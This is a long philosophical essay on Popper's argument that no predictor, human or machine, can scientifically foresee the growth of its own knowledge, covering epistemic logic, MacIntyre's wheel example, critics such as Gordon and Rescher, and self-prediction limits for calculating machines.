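# The argument that a system cannot predict the future growth of its own knowledge

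## What did Popper argue, and against whom?

Karl Popper (1902–1994) was a Vienna-born philosopher of science who taught at the London School of Economics from 1946 to 1969. He is best known for falsifiability, the idea that a theory is scientific only if some possible observation could refute it. He also argued that nobody can scientifically predict how scientific knowledge will grow, since a person who could say today exactly what scientists will find tomorrow would have found it already. Because new knowledge helps shape what happens in human societies, he concluded that nobody can scientifically predict the course of history either. He was arguing against theories of society, above all Marxism, but he worded the argument to cover anything that makes scientific predictions and explicitly included calculating machines. If the argument is sound, it applies to an AI system that tries to predict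 its own improvements.

### Historicism

Popper called his target historicism, an approach to the social sciences that takes historical prediction as their main aim and assumes that they can achieve it by finding the rhythms, patterns, laws or trends underlying the course of events. (Historians often use the word for a different view, that one has to understand each age on its own terms.) In *A Miséria do Historicismo*, the Portuguese edition of *The Poverty of Historicism*, Popper (1957) explained that he had picked an unfamiliar label so that nobody would be tempted to quarrel over what the word "really" means. He also admitted that he had built part of the position himself, adding arguments that, as far as he knew, no historicist had put forward, because he wanted a position worth attacking.

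Popper did name his opponents. *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"* (McDonough, 2021) lists those named across his books: Plato, Vico, Comte, Hegel, Marx, Mill, Spengler and Toynbee. Some were hopeful about where history was going. Auguste Comte believed that human thought passes through three stages and ends in science, and G. W. F. Hegel saw history as the unfolding of freedom. Oswald Spengler was among the pessimists. His *The Decline of the West* treats civilisations as organisms that flower and die. Popper thought the book did not deserve to be taken seriously, and he accepted a comparison with fortune-telling as fair.

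Popper's most important target was Marx. According to McDonough's summary, Marx held that each economic system contains a conflict that eventually destroys it. Feudalism gives way to capitalism when serfs revolt against lords, and capitalism to socialism when workers revolt against factory owners. Socialism becomes communism as the last capitalist habits disappear. Marx thought that no society could skip a stage and that the socialist revolution should come first where capitalism was most advanced, which was then England. He compared his law of economic development to Newton's laws of motion.

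Historicists typically compare their work to physics and argue that if astronomers can predict an eclipse long in advance, sociologists should be able to predict a revolution. *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives*, a blog post by vmasrani, reprints a passage in which Popper's historicist concedes that such forecasts will be vague about dates and details but says their scope and significance make up for it.

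Popper had a personal reason to care about this. In his autobiography, *Unended Quest* (1976), he says he became a communist in Vienna in the spring of 1919, at sixteen, and stayed one for two or three months. Then a crowd of unarmed young socialists, urged on by communists, tried to help some prisoners escape from the central police station. Shooting broke out and several young workers died. Popper was horrified by the police and also by himself. According to Marxist theory, communists should intensify the class struggle because the revolution would claim fewer victims than capitalism, and he began to ask whether any science could support that calculation. He later summarized the Marxist case as a prophecy joined to a moral rule, "Help to bring about the inevitable!" In an interview that vmasrani quotes, he called this a trap, because if socialism has to come, anyone who resists it shares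 the blame for the deaths that resistance causes, and a decent person who hates violence ends up working for the revolution.

Popper dedicated *The Poverty of Historicism* to people who had died because of the "fascist and communist belief in Inexorable Laws of Historical Destiny". The Marxist philosopher Herbert Marcuse (1959) opened his review, *Notes on the Problem of Historical Laws*, with this dedication.

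### The five steps

Popper wrote the preface to that book in July 1957, and he began it with a concession. The book had shown that historicism is a poor method, one that bears no fruit, but it had not refuted historicism. Since writing it he had found a refutation, and he summed it up in five statements. McDonough reads the first two as premises and the other three as inferences. In paraphrase they run:

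1. Premise: the growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of human history.
2. Premise: we cannot predict, by rational or scientific methods, how our scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Inference from 1 and 2: we cannot predict the future course of human history.
4. Inference from 3: there can be no "theoretical history", meaning a social science of history that would correspond to theoretical physics and serve as a basis for historical prediction.
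5. Inference from 4: historicist methods have a misconceived aim, and historicism collapses.

Popper expected little resistance to the first premise. He remarked that even people who regard ideas as mere by-products of material developments have to accept it, apparently anticipating a Marxist objection. McDonough illustrates this premise with antibiotics and the third step with Thomas Malthus, the English economist who predicted mass starvation because population would outgrow the food supply. Malthus had the best science of his day, but he could not have known what later generations would learn about growing food and limiting births.

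Popper called the second premise the decisive step. He found it convincing in itself, because if human knowledge grows at all, then "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". But he granted that this falls short of a logical proof, and for the proof he referred readers to other work, which he described as complicated. The second premise is also narrower than the first, since it concerns only scientific knowledge and scientific ways of predicting it. McDonough concludes that the argument defeats Marx but not Spengler, who claimed an intuitive feeling for destiny rather than a scientific method.

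Popper limited the argument as soon as he had stated it. It rules out predicting historical developments only to the extent that new knowledge may affect them. Economists can still test their theories by predicting that certain developments will follow under certain conditions.

The exemption rests on a distinction that Popper drew elsewhere. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he separated conditional predictions ("if X takes place, then Y will take place") from unconditional prophecies ("Y will take place"). Most predictions in natural science are conditional. McDonough gives the example of an economist who makes the same kind of prediction by saying that a given tax cut, in an economy in a given state, will raise output by two or three per cent over the next year. Marx's forecast of socialism, by contrast, is unconditional.

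Popper explained the apparent counterexample of eclipses by saying that astronomers predict them by combining a conditional law with the observation that its conditions hold. He argued that this works over long periods only for systems that are isolated, stationary and recurrent. The solar system comes close to fitting that description, but human society does not. He also thought that a trend could not take the place of a law, because a trend records what has happened over some period and can stop or reverse when the conditions behind it change. He accepted that trends exist and are useful to watch, but denied that they can justify an unconditional prediction.

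### From the first drafts to *The Open Universe*

The argument took decades to reach this form. Popper dated the book's main thesis, that belief in historical destiny is superstition and that no rational method can predict the course of history, to the winter of 1919–20. For years he shared it only with friends, because the Austrian social democrats were Marxists and the main obstacle to fascism, and he did not want to help their enemies by attacking them in print. He started writing in 1935. Early in 1936 he read a paper called "The Poverty of Historicism" to a private gathering in Brussels, and soon afterwards he read a similar one to the economist Friedrich Hayek's seminar in London. In 1937 he took a post in Christchurch, New Zealand, and according to the Hoover Institution he began writing and rewriting the manuscript at about that time. A philosophy journal rejected it, but the economics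 journal *Economica* printed it in three parts in 1944 and 1945. The English book did not appear until 1957.

In those versions Popper's main charge against the historicists was that they misunderstood the methods of physics. The strict refutation came from his separate work on determinism, particularly on the claim that science could in principle predict any event from a precise enough description of the present. One of the examples he used against that claim was a predictor that cannot predict itself. He first published the refutation in 1950 in "Indeterminism in Quantum Physics and in Classical Physics", a two-part paper in *The British Journal for the Philosophy of Science*.

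By 1957 Popper was no longer satisfied with the paper, and in the preface he referred readers to a better treatment in a *Postscript* to his first book, *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*. According to the biologist John Maynard Smith, who reviewed it in the London Review of Books, Popper began the *Postscript* as an appendix while he was preparing the English translation of the *Logic*, and it grew longer than the book itself. The relevant volume, *The Open Universe*, came out in 1982, 25 years after the preface, in roughly the state it had reached twenty years before. In it, vmasrani reports, Popper credited the technique used in the proof to a personal communication of about 1950 from Alan Turing, the mathematician who laid the foundations of computer science.

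Maynard Smith thought the volume's real subject was human freedom. He also noted that Popper's argument does not depend on quantum randomness. Popper meant it to hold even in a world that followed Newton's laws entirely.

### What Popper meant by knowledge

In ordinary speech, to know something is to be sure of it and to be right. Popper required neither. Knowledge in what he called the objective sense consists of theories, problems and arguments that people have put into words, so that others can examine them. A book can contain it and a university can teach it. All of it is provisional. Scientists propose a theory to solve a problem and then try to refute it, and if it survives they keep it until something better turns up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives his schema for this:

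P₁ → TT → EE → P₂

P₁ is the initial problem, TT a tentative theory, EE the attempt to eliminate errors, and P₂ the new problem that results from the attempt.

Popper's model for this was Einstein, whose work he encountered in the same year as the shooting in Vienna. Einstein produced a rival to Newton's mechanics, which had seemed beyond question, and then said he would regard his own theory as untenable if light from massive bodies did not show a certain shift in colour. Popper concluded that no number of successful tests establishes a theory. He called a theory's record under testing its "corroboration", and insisted that this record is a report on the past that "could not be used to predict future performance".

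In Popper's sense, knowledge grows when people propose new theories, proofs, concepts or designs and then sort them through criticism. This growth does not depend on whether anyone feels certain. To predict it in full, one would have to predict both which theories people will propose and which will survive criticism.

Popper even spoke of knowledge "without a knowing subject". That makes it fairly natural to ask what a machine knows, since one can examine the theories and proofs it has stored or produced without deciding whether it believes anything. This goes slightly beyond Popper's account, because he described objective knowledge as a product of the human mind, but his argument about prediction applies to machines as it stands.

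### Machines, and three kinds of forecast

In the 1957 preface, Popper said the promised proof shows that nothing which makes scientific predictions, "whether a human scientist or a calculating machine", can use scientific methods to work out in advance the results it will reach later. The quotation follows the English text given by naimisha_forest in *Can we predict the future course of history?*, which agrees with the Portuguese edition. Popper added that a predictor that tries gets its answer only after the event, too late to count as a prediction. Because the proof is purely logical, he took it to hold for predictors of any complexity, including "societies" of interacting predictors. A human society is one of these, which gave him the second premise, that no society can scientifically predict its own future states of knowledge. This is a claim about self-prediction, meaning a system's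 prediction of its own future states or outputs before they occur.

A self-improvement process is one in which an AI system finds and adopts changes that make it or its successors more capable. When such a change depends on an idea or design the system did not have before, the system's knowledge has grown in Popper's sense. If the system tries to forecast that change, it is attempting self-prediction.

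"Predicting the growth of knowledge" could mean at least three things. A content forecast states the discovery itself, as when a woman doing a crossword says that 14 across is "albatross". An occurrence forecast says that someone will solve a stated problem, or by what date, without giving the solution, as when she says she will finish the grid by lunch. A magnitude forecast says how much some measured ability or effect will change, but not which ideas will change it, as when she says that a month of practice will take her from twenty clues out of thirty to twenty-five. An AI system working on its successor could likewise try to write out the new training method in advance, name a date by which it will have one, or estimate the successor's score on a test.

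## Why would foreseeing a discovery amount to making it?

Popper found it convincing in itself that people cannot anticipate today what they will know only tomorrow. But this claim depends heavily on what "know" means and on how the forecaster describes the discovery. Epistemic logic, which adds a symbol for "knows" to the usual ones for "and", "or" and "not", helps with the meaning of "know". It turns the claim into a three-line derivation from two assumptions about knowledge, one of which Popper rejected.

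### The derivation

Let p be a definite statement, such as "this compound kills the malaria parasite". Let K₀p mean that a chemist knows p today, and K₁p that she will know p tomorrow. The argument uses two assumptions, both of which appear in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes*. The first, factivity, is that knowledge implies truth. If the chemist was certain of p and p turns out to be false, she never knew it. The second, closure, is that someone who knows one thing and competently deduces another from it also knows the second. Now suppose the chemist knows today that she will know p tomorrow.

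1. K₀K₁p (she knows today that she will know p tomorrow)
2. K₀(K₁p → p) (she knows that if she will know p tomorrow, then p is true)
3. K₀p (by closure, she knows p today)

So she already has the knowledge she expected to gain later. The same derivation shows that she cannot know the sentence "I do not know p, but I shall", or ¬K₀p ∧ K₁p, whichever statement she puts in place of p. To know it, she would have to know both halves. If she knew that she will know p, then by the derivation she would know p today. But she can know that she doesn't know p today only if she doesn't know it.

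Other people can foresee what someone will learn if they already know it themselves. A teacher can know on Monday that a pupil who has never heard of Pythagoras' theorem will know it by Friday, because the teacher already knows the theorem. The teacher could not know that the pupil will learn a particular theorem that neither of them knows yet. The limit therefore applies to whoever is furthest ahead. Popper needed it to apply to whole societies, which have no teacher who already knows what they will learn.

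Philosophers have long studied a closely related case, the Moore sentence "p, and I do not know p". *To Be Announced* (2020), on the logic of announcements, describes what happens when someone truthfully announces such a sentence to the person it is about. The hearer learns p, and therefore knows that the sentence is now false. A trusted colleague who told the chemist "you don't know it yet, but tomorrow you will know that this compound kills the parasite" would have the same effect. The remark would be true when the colleague began it but out of date once the chemist understood it. Popper wrote in his preface that a predictor of its own results gets the answer too late. Here the forecast arrives in time, but the chemist makes the discovery on understanding it instead of the next day.

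The logician Frederic Fitch used sentences of this type to prove that if there are any truths nobody knows, then some truths are unknowable. Popper's claim is more modest. p may be knowable, and the chemist will know it by tomorrow, but she cannot know today that she will discover it.

The chemist's inference runs from tomorrow back to today, so it works only if p does not become true overnight. If she knows that tomorrow she will know that it is raining, she can conclude that it will rain tomorrow, but not that it is raining now. Theorems and laws of nature meet the condition, and other statements can meet it if they include the date. The same difficulty arises, in the forward direction, in reasoning about programs that run several threads at once. In *Compositional Verification of Concurrency Using Past-Time Temporal Epistemic Logic* (2025), a thread may rely now on what it knew at its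 last step only if the fact is stable, meaning that nothing the other threads have done since could have changed it.

### Two forecasts that survive

The sentences "I shall learn something new" and "I shall learn whether p" sound like the forbidden one but are consistent. A small model shows this, using a standard definition of knowledge found in *Explainability Requirements as Hyperproperties* (2025). Under this definition, an agent knows a statement if it is true in every possible history that the agent cannot tell apart from the actual one, given everything observed so far. In the model, a patient has a sealed letter containing a test result, which she will open tomorrow. The result is positive in one possible history and negative in the other, and the envelope looks the same in both.

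Today she cannot tell the two histories apart, so she does not know whether the result is positive or negative. In the positive history she will know tomorrow that it is positive, and in the negative history she will know that it is negative. She therefore knows today that she will learn whether the result is positive. She also knows that she will learn something she does not know now, although what she will learn differs between the histories. In symbols, she knows today that K₁p ∨ K₁¬p, and that there is some q such that ¬K₀q ∧ K₁q.

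All of this depends on whether "some" falls inside or outside what the patient knows. She knows that she will learn some fact, but there is no particular fact that she knows she will learn. Ordinary English can hide this difference, because "she knows what she is going to find out" can mean that she knows the question or that she knows the answer.

The model suits a medical result better than a theorem. A theorem holds in every possible course of events, so on this definition everyone already knows every theorem. To cover mathematics, the model has to include histories that are impossible but that the mathematician cannot yet rule out. It also has to weaken closure, so that people know the consequences they have actually deduced, not all those they could deduce in principle. The derivation about the chemist still works, because it uses only one short inference. Some philosophers have rejected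 closure altogether in response to paradoxes about knowledge. They could resist the derivation, but they would have to explain what goes wrong in such a small step.

One of those paradoxes shows how useful a forecast without content can be. A teacher whose class meets on Monday, Wednesday and Friday announces a test next week, on a day the students cannot know beforehand. A student reasons that the test cannot be on Friday, because if it had not happened by Thursday, everyone would know the day. The same reasoning then rules out Wednesday and then Monday, so there can be no such test. Philosophers still disagree about where the reasoning goes wrong, and W. V. O. Quine denied that the students even know the announcement to be true. On the common-sense view, they know that a test is coming but not when. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a student who missed the announcement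 will be worse prepared than classmates who know that they don't know the day. A laboratory that expects someone to settle a question soon, but doesn't know how, is in much the same position as those classmates.

### If knowledge need not be true

The derivation depends on factivity, the principle that whatever is known is true, but Popper did not require scientific knowledge to be true. He calls science "a system of guesses or anticipations" in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, as quoted in Today in Science History's *Karl Raimund Popper Quotes on Knowledge*.

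If we replace "knows" with "accepts as the best theory available", the second line of the derivation fails, because people accept false theories. Eighteenth-century chemists, for example, accepted that burning things give off a substance called phlogiston, which does not exist. So a person can predict that a theory will be accepted without accepting it now. A doctor may think a fashionable theory of nutrition is worthless and still be sure that the next official guidelines will adopt it. She can even say "I don't accept this, but in ten years I probably will", if she knows that she tends to give way to colleagues.

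The philosopher Nicholas Rescher describes a sequence of claims that helps show where the derivation fails. In *The problem of future knowledge*, Rescher (2012) starts from "I think that" and "we nowadays think that", goes on to "they will then think that" and "they will eventually think that", and ends at "it is actually true that". The derivation goes from what people will think to what is true, and then back to what the forecaster thinks now. Rescher argues that for substantial scientific claims, nobody can get to the last claim in the sequence. The American philosopher C. S. Peirce hoped that the scientific community's opinion in the long run would coincide with the truth. If he had been right, anyone who knew that opinion would know the truth today, and the derivation would work for the long run, though not for the next ten years.

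A weaker connection between foreseeing a discovery and making it remains. If the doctor expects to accept the theory because better evidence will come in, she has a reason to take it more seriously now. She has no such reason if she expects fashion or fatigue to persuade her, and even when she does have one, it doesn't produce the contradiction that Popper wanted.

If Popper insisted on the strict sense of "know", the derivation would be valid, but on his own view nobody knows in that sense that any theory is true, or any forecast that depends on one. The growth of knowledge would be unpredictable in the same sense as tomorrow's weather. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects similarly to using David Hume's doubts about induction to explain why the students cannot know about their test. Those doubts would explain it, but they would also rule out all other knowledge of the future.

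Popper's account of how knowledge grows, by proposal and then criticism, suggests a better way to defend the claim. We can predict without contradiction that a theory that has already been proposed will survive criticism, though Popper distrusted such predictions. But anyone who predicts in full a theory that nobody has proposed yet has just proposed it, whether or not it is true.

### MacIntyre's wheel

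The moral philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre gave this version its best-known form. He had attended Popper's lectures as a student in London in the 1940s, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alasdair Chalmers MacIntyre*. In chapter 8 of *After Virtue* (1981), he asks why social scientists have found no laws with real predictive power, and his first answer is an example he credits to Popper. Two people in the Old Stone Age are talking about the future, and one predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. The other asks what a wheel is. The first struggles to describe a rim, spokes, a hub and perhaps an axle, then stops, aghast, because nobody is going to invent the wheel now that he has invented it by describing it.

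The example doesn't depend on factivity or closure. It also works for theories that turn out to be false. Someone who predicted the phlogiston theory in detail in 1600 would have founded it a century early. The example therefore fits Popper's idea of knowledge better than the derivation does.

MacIntyre restricted the claim to inventions and discoveries that involve a "radically new" concept. He anticipated the objection that Jules Verne predicted flying machines, as did whoever made up the story of Icarus much earlier. He answered that anyone who has the concepts of a bird and a machine can combine them, so a flying machine is new but not radically new. He added that he was concerned with predictions that have rational grounds, whereas Verne foretold aeroplanes only in the sense in which Mother Shipton, the legendary English prophetess, is supposed to have done. A conceptual innovation is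 a discovery that nobody can state beforehand because it needs concepts nobody has yet.

The wheel is not clearly a radical novelty. To describe it, as he does, the forecaster must use words his companion can follow, such as "round", "turn" and "stick". By that measure, a wheel is also a combination of things people already understood. MacIntyre gives no test for telling radical novelty from combination, and there may be no sharp line between them.

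This matters less than it might seem, because a full description reveals the design in either case, though the amount of work left to do varies. Verne's readers still had to find a light enough engine and a way of steering, because the idea was only a small part of inventing the aeroplane. The wheel is an unusually favourable example because the idea is most of the invention. A more cautious conclusion would be that a forecast reveals as much of a discovery as it states. The Stone Age forecaster could have avoided inventing the wheel by predicting only that somebody would find an easier way to bring a carcass home within ten years.

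MacIntyre thought that philosophers have very few valid proofs of logical impossibility, perhaps none, because their concepts are seldom precise enough. A critic might object that, if innovation is unpredictable, nobody can rule out a future genius who finds a way to predict it. MacIntyre replied that he had no proof against this, but could not make enough sense of the suggestion to agree or disagree with it. He also thought that the limit did not depend on any mystery about human minds. He said that computers simulating a wide range of human behaviour would be unable to predict radical conceptual innovation for the same reasons as people, even if an engineer could explain their every movement.

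### Detail against security

Many forecasts fall between describing the wheel spoke by spoke and predicting "an easier way to drag a carcass." Rescher applies a general principle to them: other things being equal, the more informative a forecast is, the less secure it is. He gives the example of a tree that looks about 25 feet tall. He is quite sure that its height is between 20 and 30 feet, virtually certain that it is between 15 and 35, and completely sure that it is between one inch and 100 yards.

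This follows from elementary probability when one claim entails another. If A entails B, then B is true whenever A is, so P(A) ≤ P(B). "Someone will find a malaria vaccine by 2040 that works by blocking this protein" entails "someone will find a malaria vaccine by 2040", which entails "someone will find a malaria vaccine". Removing detail in this way never makes a forecast less likely to be true, though the vaguer forecast may still be unlikely.

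Much like Popper, Rescher thinks we can in principle predict that scientists will make a certain discovery, but not what its nature will be. His main reason is conceptual innovation. Newton could not have understood quantum physics without first learning a great deal of later science. The ancients knew swords well, but telling them that a sword contains carbon or conducts electricity would not have helped, because they had no concept of either. Often nobody has yet thought to ask the question that a discovery will answer. While studying chicken cholera, Louis Pasteur accidentally injected some chickens with a weak culture. They fell ill but recovered, and they stayed healthy when he later gave them a dose strong enough to kill an ordinary chicken. He began to ask why only after seeing this result.

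Conceptual innovation rules out one of the two forecasts that were logically possible. The chemist can predict that she will learn whether p only if she can state p. If p involves a conceptual innovation, she cannot state it yet, so she can predict only that she will learn something. It is also unclear whether she could assign a sensible probability to something she has never thought of.

Rescher also claims that the more important an innovation is, the less anyone can predict it. This seems too strong, because mathematicians have often known for decades which result they most wanted. The claim is also partly true by definition, since part of his reason is that unpredictability helps make an innovation important. He is more convincing when he argues that we cannot estimate how much knowledge remains undiscovered. Geologists can estimate how much oil is still undiscovered because they know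 the size of the earth and can compare what they have explored with what they have not. Nobody can make that comparison for knowledge, because nobody knows the size of everything there is to discover. Yet he is confident that future science will predict and control nature better than ours does, which is itself a very crude forecast of magnitude, since it gives a direction but no number.

### The Riemann hypothesis

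Mathematics offers a case in which nobody lacked the concepts. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann studied the zeta function, which for s greater than 1 is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

and which mathematicians extend to every complex number except 1. It equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Riemann's hypothesis was that all its other zeros have real part exactly 1/2. The zeros control how evenly the prime numbers are spread, so a great deal of number theory depends on them. The proof came in November 2026, with the help of AI.

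For the 167 years in between, a student could write the Riemann hypothesis on one line. Most experts believed it, and they proved many theorems that assumed it, so they were using the discovery before anyone had made it. They could forecast that someone would settle the question, and argue about when.

According to the derivation, a mathematician in 2000 could not have known that someone would prove the hypothesis unless she already knew that it was true. She could, however, forecast that someone would prove or disprove it without knowing which. The same holds for degrees of confidence. Nobody can prove a false statement, so if she was 90 per cent confident that the hypothesis was true, she could put the chance of anyone ever proving it at no more than 90 per cent.

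If in 2000 she had announced what the whole proof would say, line by line, her colleagues could have checked it. If every line held up, the proof would have dated from 2000. If there had been a gap, the forecast would have been incomplete at that point. In mathematics a full content forecast is the discovery, because a proof contains the evidence that it is correct. This is not quite true in chemistry, where the first chemist to write down the formula of a successful drug has identified the compound but still needs a trial to find out that it works.

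The example also shows that the derivation misses the difference between knowing that something is true and knowing why. If an infallible oracle had told mathematicians in 2000 that someone would prove the hypothesis, they would have known at once that it was true, but they would still have had no proof. Foreseeing that they would know p would have given them only p, and they wanted to know why p was true.

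A person can refer to a proof without having it. If every possible text in a formal language is listed, shortest first and alphabetically among texts of equal length, then "the first text that proves the hypothesis" picks out exactly one text, provided the language contains a proof. A mathematician in 2000 could have used this phrase without any idea of what the text contained. MacIntyre noticed the same thing in chess. Suppose a player knows that he and his identical twin always make the same move in the same endgame position, and then hears that his brother faced this position yesterday. He can predict that he will make "the same move as my brother", but he cannot yet predict whether he will move his knight or his bishop. Anyone who claims to have foreseen a discovery should therefore say under which description they foresaw it, because if the description only refers to the answer without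 stating it, the discovery still has to be made.

### Is the argument true by definition?

David Gordon, a senior fellow at the Mises Institute in the United States, thinks the whole argument rests on a trick with words. In *Popper and the Course of History*, published in Mises Wire, he argues that Popper has not refuted the Marxist prediction, though Gordon himself thinks it is false.

Gordon begins with the seemingly naive point that we can predict a good part of what people will know in the future, because they will still know most of the mathematics and science that we know now. Popper's defenders will answer that he meant only the knowledge people will have then and do not have now. Gordon thinks this answer makes the claim true by definition, since we can't already have knowledge that is defined as knowledge we don't have yet. But the definition doesn't limit our ability to predict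 what people will accept. It only means that when such a prediction succeeds, the thing predicted no longer counts as future knowledge.

Gordon compares Popper to a professor who tells his class that they will not know the right answers to some of the exam questions, because you can't know the right answer to a question you don't know the right answer to. That reason is a tautology, and it does not show that the exam contains any such questions. Popper's argument likewise does not show that people will ever know anything that we don't know now. Gordon agrees that they will, since the past is full of discoveries that nobody anticipated, and he expects more. He objects to Popper's claim to have established this by logic.

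This criticism is partly unfair to the argument. The professor says only that the unknown is unknown, while the derivation leads to a further claim, that if the chemist does not know p, she also does not know that she will come to know it. Someone could deny this by supposing that a forecaster might see a discovery coming without yet having it, and factivity and closure are needed to rule that out. Gordon also treats it as mere relabelling when a successful forecast stops being about future knowledge. In the wheel example, the new label reflects a real change, since the tribe now has the idea of the wheel ten years early.

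Gordon's point about acceptance is stronger. He takes Popper to mean by "knowledge" roughly what people accept as part of science and other disciplines. In that sense, a forecaster can name an existing theory and predict, without contradiction, that scientists will come to accept it. Popper would need the wheel example to rule this out, but it covers only ideas that nobody has put forward yet.

The best reply to the exam analogy is that Popper took the growth of knowledge as an empirical premise and never tried to prove it. He wrote that *if* knowledge grows, then people cannot anticipate today what they will know only tomorrow. Gordon accepts the premise as a good conjecture, so he and Popper disagree less about the future than about how to describe the argument. Popper did describe it badly. Gordon quotes him as claiming that it is impossible to predict the course of history "for strictly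 logical reasons", but an argument with an empirical premise cannot show that logic alone makes prediction impossible.

The premise that people will go on making discoveries is also uncomfortable for Popper in particular. It is itself a forecast about the course of history, and the main evidence for it is that people have made discoveries up to now. Popper had objected to the historicists that a trend cannot justify an unconditional prediction, and the same objection applies here. He could consistently hold the premise as a conjecture open to refutation, but then his refutation of historicism is also a conjecture.

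A historicist could therefore escape the argument by denying that anything important is left to discover. Rescher notes that some physicists believed this in the 1890s, and repeats an apocryphal story about a United States patent commissioner who resigned because he thought nothing was left to invent. Rescher accepts that science might end one day, but objects that nobody could ever establish that it had, because the lack of a good reason to expect further change is not itself a good reason to expect none. If scientists stopped making discoveries, they could not tell whether nothing was left to find or they had just run out of ideas.

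## Can a machine be proved unable to predict its own future results?

Popper did not regard his remark about today's and tomorrow's knowledge as a proof, and he used machines to construct one. A calculating machine can print a forecast without believing anything, so we can ask whether the forecast is correct and arrives in time without first deciding what knowledge is. Popper gave a first version of the argument in 1950 and returned to it in section 22 of *The Open Universe*.

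Popper was arguing there against "scientific determinism", the doctrine that a predictor inside the world could in principle calculate any event in advance, with any desired precision. To refute it, he needed only one event that no such predictor could calculate. For his case against historicism, he also had to show that the unpredictable events include discoveries that change history.

### Popper's predictor

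In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew the forces and positions of everything in nature and could calculate the whole future from them. Popper's predictor is in effect a physical version of this intelligence. According to Takács's *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will*, it has all the laws of physics and can do all the relevant mathematics and logic. But it also takes up room, needs time to work, affects whatever is near it, and is part of the system whose future it has to predict.

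Suppose at time 0 the machine receives a complete description of itself and of everything that will act on it. It has to print an exact description of its own state at a later time T, and finish before T, since otherwise it is only recording what has happened. The printout will still be there at T, along with whatever traces the calculation has left in the machine's memory. The machine therefore has to predict its own prediction as well as everything else about itself.

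Popper argued that predicting another object avoids the problem of self-prediction only while that object does not react to the predictor. Once it reacts, its future depends on what the predictor does, so the predictor must again predict itself. Complete separation would require what he called a "one-way membrane", which would let information reach the predictor but let no influence back. No such membrane exists, but the influence can be negligible, as when an astronomer predicting Jupiter's position next year ignores the gravitational pull of her own computer.

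People often treat three separate obstacles to self-prediction as one. The machine may not have enough time, it may be unable to describe itself completely, or its forecast may change what happens.

### Not enough time

Suppose the machine predicts itself by simulation, and each simulated step takes ten real ones. To predict its state at step 1,000, it needs 10,000 steps, so the answer arrives 9,000 steps late. Faster hardware doesn't help, because the machine it has to simulate is then faster too. Even with no overhead, the simulation would reach step 1,000 only when the machine did. The narrator of Laurence Sterne's novel *Tristram Shandy* has a similar problem with his autobiography, since after a year of writing he has only reached the first day of his life.

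Often, though, a machine can take a shortcut. The controller of a fixed-cycle traffic light, for example, can use a single division to work out which lamp will be on at noon a month from now. So the argument from time also requires that no shortcut works in general. Popper credited his proof technique to Turing, whose best-known argument establishes a claim of this kind.

Suppose a program F can take any other program and work out, well before step n, whether that program will print 0 or 1 at step n. We can then write a program D that runs F on D itself and prints the opposite of F's answer at step n. F is therefore either wrong about D or too slow. In 1936 Turing used a similar construction to show that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to decide, for every program, whether it will ever stop.

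The argument rules out a shortcut that works for every program, but many particular programs still have one, as the traffic light does.

### Incomplete self-description

If the machine has to print its state at T symbol by symbol, the printout must contain a copy of itself and at least one more symbol about the rest of the machine. A printout of n symbols would then have to contain at least n + 1, which no finite printout can do.

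However, this rules out only a description written out in full. Programmers have long known how to write a program that prints its own complete text, essentially by using the instruction "print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks". A machine that can use abbreviations can hold a detailed description of itself in a small space.

Popper also tried to derive the result from the logician Kurt Gödel's proof that a consistent formal system containing enough arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Suppose someone will ask the machine tomorrow whether all the information it then holds is consistent. Popper argued that, since the machine will be unable to decide this, it cannot predict today whether it will come up with an answer.

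The philosophers Stefan Rummens and Stefaan Cuypers replied in 2010 that an engineer could build a machine that responds to every mathematical question with an error message. Anyone, including the machine, could predict that response. Popper could answer that his predictor has to be able to do all the relevant mathematics, which rules out this machine, but his argument would then hold only for an ideal machine.

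### Self-defeat and the two lights

Popper called the influence of a prediction on the predicted event the "Oedipus effect". In the legend, an oracle foretells that Oedipus will kill his father, so his parents abandon him as a baby, and he later kills his father without recognising him. The prophecy helps to make itself true, whereas a proof of unpredictability requires a forecast that makes itself false.

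The simplest example is a box with a red light and a green light, which Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, uses to examine what determinism implies. When the box receives the forecast that it will flash green, it flashes red, and when it receives the forecast that it will flash red, it flashes green. With the timetable from a similar example in Takács, the challenge goes like this:

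1. Before 11:59, the predictor can learn anything it likes about the box and the rest of the world, and can use as much computing power as it likes. It even learns that the box will do the opposite of what it forecasts.
2. At 11:59, it has to press a green button or a red button to record its forecast. Both buttons send a signal to the box.
3. At noon, the box lights the lamp of the other colour.

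Let P be 1 if the predictor presses green and 0 if it presses red, and let A be 1 if the green lamp lights and 0 if the red one does. The wiring makes A = 1 − P. For the forecast to be right, A has to equal P, so P = 1 − P, which gives P = 1/2. But P can only be 0 or 1, so the forecast cannot be right.

More information or speed would not let the predictor give the box a forecast that remains true after the box receives it, because the box waits for the button. The predictor may still be able to work out exactly what will happen. Suppose it presses green whenever it can't find a forecast that would come true. It can then calculate that it will press green and that the red lamp will light. If it stores "red" in memory that the box can't read, the stored forecast will be right and the one it gave with the button will be wrong.

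Most things that react to forecasts are easier to forecast than the box. If a candidate's supporters become complacent when the polls look good, a published forecast of x per cent might give her 70 − x/3 per cent of the vote. A forecast of 60 would then give her only 50, but a forecast of 52.5 would give her exactly 52.5, and a pollster who knows how voters react can work out that number. The box has no correct forecast because it has only two settings and always switches to the one that wasn't forecast. It is a rather special device, but anyone could build one, and a single counterexample is enough to refute a doctrine about every event.

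### Minds, machines and outside observers

The box comes from a debate about free will. In the 1960s the brain scientist Donald MacKay imagined that the brain is as mechanical as clockwork and that scientists could calculate what a man will decide. If they showed him the forecast, reading it would change his brain, but they had calculated it for a brain that had not read it. MacKay concluded that, for the man himself, the decision is "logically indeterminate" until he makes it.

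Takács adapts this to a man called Peter, who reads a forecast of his own decision on a monitor. She argues that he can never predict his own decisions with certainty, because reading the forecast changes the brain state it was based on. But that change need not alter his decision. Someone who reads that he is about to order coffee will usually still order it. Her argument guarantees a failure only if Peter behaves like the box at least sometimes.

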